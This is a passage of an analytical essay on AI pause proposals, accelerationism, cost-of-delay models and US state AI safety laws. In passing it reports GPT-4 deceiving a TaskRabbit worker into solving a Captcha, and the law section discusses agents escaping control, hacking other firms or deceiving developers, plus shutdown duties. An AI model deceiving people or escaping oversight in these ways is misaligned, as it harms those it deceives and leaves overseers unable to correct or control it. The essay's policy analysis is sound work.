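Some critics feared the opposite, that a pause would never end. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, cited temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. This fear is hard to reconcile with the fear of a jump, which would happen only if the pause ended. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either need increasingly harsh international enforcement or collapse, and that a collapse after many years would cause the largest jump.

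### What would anyone have done with the time?

The objection that has held up best is that six months would have taught researchers little. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is part of the case for the September 2026 pacing plan.

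The comparison with bacteria is slightly overstated. The Future of Life Institute had pointed to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which documents how the model could be prompted to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. More importantly, Amodei's objection covers only half of what the institute wanted. A government can set up a regulator, train auditors or write a liability law without waiting for a deceptive model. A government that had started in 2023 would have had three years of practice by the time the dangerous models arrived.

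Amodei is probably right about alignment research, though, and many advocates of caution said something similar at the time. Astral Codex Ten calls their alternative a surgical pause. The leading developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous, when experiments on it would be most useful, and then stop for as long as their lead allowed. If China were two years behind, they could stop for slightly less than two years. But they might not recognise the right moment, or the size of their lead, until it was too late.

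The institute cited genetic engineering as its precedent. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1975, scientists and officials met at Asilomar in California, prohibited some experiments and wrote guidelines for the rest. The guidelines replaced the halt, and the field flourished. This is a good example of a short pause with a definite task. But those who stopped were mostly scientists whose colleagues would judge them by the same rules, and they were not competing for customers.

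### The harms already here

Four researchers rejected the letter for a different reason. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", which the institute had cited in support of the letter. They replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded.

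They complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and neglected what companies were already doing. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice and pollutes the information supply, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns.

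They also objected to the language, arguing that describing software as a mind leads people to trust its output and moves the blame from the company to the product. This point holds whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. If a hiring program turns down women, for example, saying that the AI "decided" this draws attention away from the firm that sold it and the employer who used it.

The four called for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They agreed that tech leaders should not make the decisions alone, but said that academics should not either, since many depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for migrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. This extends the argument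 from consent to people whom AI has already harmed. Mitchell, who also raised active harms with Reuters, called ignoring them "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The letter addressed some ongoing harms, despite the charge that it addressed none. In it, the Future of Life Institute mentioned propaganda and unelected tech leaders and asked for watermarks and liability, as the four partly acknowledged. It left out bias, surveillance, data theft and the treatment of workers. In its reply, the institute called discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and concentrated economic power "deeply concerning", and said that work on present and future harms was not mutually exclusive. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in a letter to US policymakers about both. The signatories also had broader concerns than their critics supposed. Many of those who spoke to Struckman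 and Kupiec worried chiefly about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give the best argument from the present-harms side against working on present harms and extinction risk at once. They accept that the two kinds of work could help each other, but say that longtermist arithmetic prevents it, because even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any injustice today. They add that the 1% is only an opinion, since no one has observed repeated extinctions from which to calculate a probability.

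The second point is serious because the size of the risk is a guess. The first is weaker than it looks. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations, so a person can reject longtermism and still think the risk deserves urgent attention. It is hard to establish whether that attention reduces the attention given to present harms. Loi and colleagues note that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they do not show that the money would otherwise have gone to exploited workers.

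The present-harms view has support well beyond the four researchers. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy, and several said nearer risks concerned them more than existential ones. Of the panel, 55% were worried about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. However, the question was about risks to democratic societies, so extinction was an unlikely answer.

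### From a pause to a prohibition

No pause took place. In September 2023, when more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that companies were caught in a "race to the bottom" and that the letter had never been likely to stop them. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed, had already told Struckman and Kupiec that he expected no pause, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The institute believed that the companies would privately have welcomed a pause. If so, an open letter was the wrong way to get one, because it gave no company any assurance that the others would pause too.

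The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with a much more modest request on 30 May 2023. Its one-sentence statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reports more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the harms people already suffer also needed attention.

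The heads of the leading companies could easily sign this sentence because it required nothing of them. But having signed it, they can no longer say they did not know about the risk, which makes the argument from consent harder for them to answer.

The Future of Life Institute followed with a stronger demand on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on building superintelligence. The prohibition would end only once most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic,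 Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

The new statement corrects two faults of the old letter. It replaces the deadline with conditions, so it does not expire before people have learned anything, and one of those conditions is public agreement. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as saying that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK". The institute's own poll, published at the same time, found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

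However, the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether buy-in means a poll, a vote in Congress or a treaty. Experts who disagree as deeply as LeCun and Yampolskiy could fail to reach a consensus for decades, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice. Russell described the prohibition more modestly, as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

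## Effective accelerationism and the cost of delay

The Future of Life Institute argues that safety researchers need more time. Effective accelerationists see delay as a loss because they believe every year without better technology means more avoidable poverty, illness and death. Their movement, e/acc for short, predates the 2023 letter. Its earliest known mention is in a newsletter that four anonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. The best known of them posted as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry that AI could kill everyone.

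Verdon and his co-founders based their case for acceleration on physics, while Marc Andreessen, the most prominent investor to adopt the label, made the much better argument that AI could save lives.

### Thermodynamics and the "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source of energy drives a collection of matter, as sunlight drives the surface of the Earth, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. Living things are such arrangements, and they absorb still more energy by copying themselves, so Jezos and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the physics. They see intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation, since an animal that spots patterns can find food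 without waiting for its descendants to evolve. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made up of many people, and capitalism, which moves resources among them, as a form of intelligence.

From this they conclude that governments should leave the process alone. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation reduces variance and so slows adaptation. They want people to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture more and more energy. They have no particular loyalty to the human body and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

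The physics is weaker than this argument needs. The theorem behind it compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a constant. The formula explains why a smashed cup does not reassemble itself. But which changes happen, and how fast, also depends on the barriers in their way, so the most likely future is not necessarily the one that produces the most entropy. A log can lie in a shed for decades, even though burning it would release a lot of energy.

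Even if the physics were correct, it would not show that growth is good. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe "wants" her nutrients back in the soil. The doctor's reasoning fails because what nature tends to do and what people ought to do are different questions. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than a living forest does, so anyone who prefers the forest must have a reason other than physics. Jezos and bayeslord have such a reason, since they value intelligence and consciousness, but they did not get it from the physics. If the universe tended toward growth as strongly as they believe, a pause of a few years would hardly matter.

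Fisher's theorem has the same gap. Fitness in biology means leaving more descendants, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria are very fit. Variance also helps a population adapt only when failures kill some members and spare the rest, so an accident that killed everyone would end the adaptation.

One of Jezos and bayeslord's arguments doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They argue that regulators work from simple models of a system too complex for anyone to predict, so their interventions go wrong. Economists have made this point about central planning for most of a century, and it is a good reason to distrust detailed rules about how to build AI. But a company that releases a powerful new model is also intervening in a system it can't predict.

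### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published on his investment firm's website on 16 October. He names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He trusts markets to direct it because the relevant knowledge is spread among buyers and sellers. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

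Andreessen shares the effective accelerationist label with the movement's founders but differs from them on the place of humans. Verdon, one of the founders, calls himself a post-humanist, and a post-humanist could regard the replacement of people by machines as progress. Andreessen insists that machines work for us and calls humanity the apex predator, so his case for AI depends on AI being good for people.

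In a short passage on AI, Andreessen says medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end.

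Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is hard to defend. If preventing a life-saving AI is murder, then so is releasing one that kills, but he applies the word only to people who want to slow down. The question about medicine is less damaging to the accelerationist case than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's letter did leave narrower research alone, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins could have continued through the pause. But an accelerationist can answer that the largest medical gains will come from the most capable general systems, which the institute wanted to pause. If that is right, people will die who could have been saved without the delay, and anyone who favors the delay should be able to say how many.

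### What a year costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and nearly every disease. A year's delay would then cost about 60 million lives. In return, safety researchers would get an extra year, which might make it less likely that the system kills everyone. Counting only people now alive, the delay breaks even when

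reduction in risk = f × 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion

where f is the share of deaths that AI would prevent. If f is close to 1, the year has to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.27%.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents nearly all deaths | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
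| AI prevents nearly all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.006 points |

Counting future people lowers the threshold because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a one-year delay would mean another year of deaths before the cures arrive. The figure of 100 billion is only an illustration. It is roughly twelve times the present population, which is modest for all of future history.

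Delaying superintelligence by a year could still mean a full year of preventable deaths, or 60 million, even if new treatments need years of trials. If cures would take ten years to spread after superintelligence arrives, the delay moves the whole ten years back. The loss would be much smaller only if the trials are the bottleneck and can continue during the delay. The table also leaves out the extra year of exposure to nuclear war or engineered plagues, from which a safe superintelligence might protect people. If that exposure carried a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the first threshold would rise to about 0.83 points.

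Other refinements strengthen the case for caution. The table counts every death equally, which is fair if AI ends ageing, because an 80-year-old who died would then lose as many centuries as anyone else. If AI gave only another 15 years to each person who would have died, and the average person alive has 40 years left, the first threshold would drop to about 0.27 points.

Whether to accept a year's delay then depends on how much safer it would make us, which nobody has measured. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should accept the delay, even in the case most favourable to Andreessen, if it removes at least 7% of the danger. At a 1% chance, it would have to remove nearly three-quarters. For Prakash Narayanan, who puts the chance at zero, no delay is worthwhile. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10%, and if Dario Amodei is right that an extra year or two of research could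 greatly reduce the risk, a year's delay would do several times more good than harm. So a person can agree with Andreessen that delay leads to deaths and still want to slow down.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have analyzed this trade-off more carefully. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries some chance of ending humanity each year it is used. He then calculates how long people should keep using it.

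His rule compares the growth rate divided by the yearly risk with the value of a year of life, measured in years of ordinary spending. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the first number is 10. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the second is about 6. Under this rule, people should keep using AI as long as the second number is below the first. As people get richer, they value life more and extra money less, so at some point they should stop.

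How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, Jones finds that they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, below the current value of life, and they shouldn't start at all. Jones chose these risks for illustration and says they are completely made up, but the sharp change in the answer is useful because experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two.

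In a second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI. These are the highest risks they should accept when the coefficient is 2.

| What AI does if it goes well | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Gives everybody unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |

In this model, the prospect of unlimited wealth barely raises the risk people should accept, because there is a ceiling on how happy wealth can make anyone. Halving the death rate justifies much more risk, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh years of life gained directly against the chance of losing their lives. This supports Andreessen's argument from lives saved. It also undermines much of the rest of his manifesto, where he promises goods as cheap as pencils, because abundance alone justifies very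 little risk.

When Jones gives future generations much more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. It rises in the second case because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, which would deny longer lives to everyone still to come. Future people are therefore a strong reason to wait for a safer system, but they can also be a reason to oppose a permanent ban such as the one Bernie Sanders wants.

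Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option to wait while researchers reduce the danger. Houlden's extension, also called *The AI Dilemma*, allows for safety progress during a pause. The original code for the extension contained an error, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pause was the best choice for certain parameter values.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that Americans would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of dying, judging by what they pay to avoid other risks. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. Accelerationists could support this spending, since funding safety research does not have to delay AI development.

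### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom's early work on extinction gave advocates of caution one of their main arguments, but his recent work is more useful to accelerationists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will eventually die too.

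His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live around 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everybody. The answer is any risk below 97%. With a much smaller gain, to 60 years instead of 1,400, the same sum allows a risk of up to 33%.

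The 97% figure has little bearing on most of the debate, because most advocates of caution want superintelligence later, or after proof of safety, rather than never. The results about how long to wait are more relevant. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Under this assumption, waiting is worthwhile until the risk that another year removes is smaller than the risk of dying during that year.

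*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly finds optimal delays of a few years or less, but these depend on an assumption about how fast people die. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. This gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. The actual rate is 0.73% a year, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. Using that rate in the same model makes most of the delays much longer.

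| Risk if launched today | Share of risk removed each year | Bostrom's wait | Wait at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11.7 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction still matters a good deal for a person who thinks the risk is 20% and falling slowly, since it turns a delay of months into one of about a decade. A person who thinks the risk is 5% and falling slowly should launch at once with or without the correction.

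Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. He expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can experiment on the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 5% a year until AGI arrives, 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, and 25% a year for the year after that. The best pause is then about nine months, beginning when AGI is ready and before anyone deploys it widely. If the pace of development before AGI can also be chosen, he favors reaching AGI sooner than the default schedule in many scenarios, and he summarizes the overall strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

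This is close to the surgical pause that some critics of the 2023 letter wanted, and it depends just as much on a long lead. Bostrom puts the leader's advantage at a few months. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. Researchers would surely learn a lot from working with the real system, but a system capable of recursive self-improvement might change too quickly to study.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarised Bostrom's message as "we should go for it", but Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as a national security exemption that moves the work into secret military programmes. In his analysis, he counts only people who already exist. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the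 risk of extinction.

Even people now alive have different interests in how soon superintelligence arrives. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill may have no chance of seeing it if it takes ten years, and loses little if an early launch goes wrong. A healthy 20-year-old can wait and has far more to lose. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or sick, is a reason to go faster. This is a serious moral argument for speed, and neither e/acc's founders nor Andreessen made it as clearly.

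### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. His essay "My techno-optimism" appeared in late November 2023, and Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen.

Buterin agrees with Andreessen on much. He points out that life expectancy rose so much in the twentieth century that both world wars look like brief dips on the graph, and he thinks even a decade of delay in technology can do terrible harm. But he doesn't think progress corrects its own mistakes. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it. He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become more capable than people, and he fears that it would let a very small group control a whole country without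 the cooperation of soldiers or officials.

Buterin's alternative is d/acc. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) lists "decentralized", "democratic" and "differentiated defensive" as meanings of the "d". The idea is to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, without giving one government or company control of them. Examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses and software with fewer security holes. Some investors have taken up d/acc. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, promoted a programme for founders planning companies of this kind. The programme pays them a stipend for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

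Bostrom had already described this idea in 2002, calling it differential technological development. He recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that a defence against a new weapon would exist before many groups had the weapon.

D/acc can lower the risk without delaying any cures, so it avoids the trade-off in the earlier calculations. If a protective technology and a year's delay each cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.73 percentage points, they would bring the same benefit, but only the delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Where d/acc works, it is therefore the form of caution that loses the fewest lives. It works best against people who misuse AI, for example to make a virus, because a good air filter stops a virus whoever designed it. It is less convincing against a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for an attack that nobody had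 prepared for. In the environmental successes that Buterin mentions, people also had decades to notice and repair the damage.

D/acc also faces a practical difficulty, because many defensive tools are useful for attack. An AI system that finds security holes for engineers to fix will find them for a thief as well. Such a tool puts defence first only if defenders get it early and somebody withholds it from everyone else. D/acc therefore still requires slowing some things down, and Buterin accepts this. In his 2025 essay he discussed, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

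### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

When OpenAI's board removed Altman, it complained about his honesty and did not mention speed. Many people still saw a battle between the camps, because two of the directors had links to effective altruism, OpenAI's charter puts its mission of safe AI ahead of profit, and accelerationists celebrated Altman's return as a victory. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 a law firm that OpenAI had hired to review the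 episode blamed a breakdown in trust, and found that neither the pace of development nor product safety had caused the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, did think safety was one of the subjects on which the board could not rely on Altman. She later said he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The outcome matters more to the argument about delay than the motive. OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board the legal power to overrule the company's commercial interests. When the board used that power to remove Sam Altman, it had to reinstate him within a week because the staff and investors could take the work elsewhere. Bostrom's late pause would need someone inside a leading company to stop the launch of its most valuable product yet.

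### E/acc after 2023

E/acc was most visible in late 2023, when Andreessen and Garry Tan had put the label in their social media profiles. That December, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, publicly warned against bringing its "move fast and break things" attitude to AI. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, some technology executives used the movement's language to welcome the prospect of lighter regulation.

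By 2026 the label mattered much less than the policies. Some supporters, such as Narayanan, had dropped it. Verdon was running Extropic, a hardware company that had raised $14.1 million to build AI chips that exploit thermodynamics, according to the supportive post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued an October 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the heading "Perennial". By then the investors had moved much of their effort into politics and were spending heavily on campaigns against AI regulation. In politics they talked about growth, competition and the danger of letting a few large companies write the rules, and seldom mentioned entropy.

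## State laws, federal pre-emption and campaign money

The first big political fight over AI safety rules took place in California. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. States have since passed milder laws, President Trump has tried to override them, and both camps have spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

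### What SB 1047 would have required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that much arithmetic, so only a few very rich companies could reach the threshold. The bill also applied to any company that trained such a model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

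The bill concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. It included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

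The bill required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted version of the plan. Before releasing the model, they had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

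Under the shutdown requirement, a developer had to be able to stop training and switch off every copy of the model that it controlled, but it did not have to recall copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to check who their biggest customers were and be able to cut them off.

Developers would have had to pay for harm their models caused only if the attorney general showed a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care. If the violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages.

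### The arguments and the veto

Senator Wiener argued that companies were making safety promises nobody could enforce. His office pointed out that the developers themselves acknowledged the risks, and said voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". Supporters also thought the bill required little. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized most of its requirements as having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

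Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 as a threat to innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Opponents also worried about start-ups. Almost none would have faced direct costs, because few start-ups spend $100 million on one training run. But many build on open models that larger companies publish, and the bill would have given those companies a reason to stop publishing them, because their duty of care extended to copies held by other people. Meta can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how a stranger uses one on a laptop. People who think that open release of the most capable models is dangerous will see discouraging it as a merit of the bill.

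The scientific objection was harder to answer. In 2024 there was no agreed test for whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk", and the best practices auditors were supposed to follow hardly existed. Courts apply standards of reasonable care to new products before the science has settled, partly by comparing a company with its competitors, and the bill required them to do this. Such a comparison can identify the most careless developer in an industry, but it is much less useful if the whole industry is careless.

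Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Wiener's office complained that it was contradictory to fault the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

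Newsom's objection about settings makes more sense for a program that screens job applicants than for catastrophic risk, because a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. He had a stronger case when he asked for rules based on more evidence, though he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Disclosure instead of precaution

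After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. A California Assembly analysis (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which matters if AI systems are going to build their own successors inside companies.

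New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but said the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The main differences, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, are that New York requires incident reports sooner, makes large developers disclose who owns them, and gives a new state office the power to write further rules.

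Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which brought back the yearly outside audit. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | SB 315 (Illinois, mostly from 2028) |
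|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No release at unreasonable risk | yes | no | no | no |
| Ability to shut models down | yes | no | no | no |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | no | yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A disclosure requirement doesn't depend on knowing how good a company's tests are, because the company can describe them honestly either way. But each company writes its own plan, and SB 53 doesn't stop a company that follows a weak plan from releasing a dangerous model. The penalties are also small. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations.

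SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, leaving out many of the near misses for which a reporting system is most useful. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escaped and hacked another company without hurting anyone would generally not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own could trigger a report as soon as it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

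### The attempts to override the states

Accelerationists' main answer to these laws is federal pre-emption. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years by withholding federal money from those that did. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that removed the moratorium (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). In November Trump urged House Republicans to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill (Common Dreams, 2025, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*), but that attempt also failed.

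Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, since only Congress can override the states in this way, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband grants to states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order could not block the states.

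The administration got some of what it wanted in Colorado before any judge had ruled. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued the state over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important testing requirements. In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

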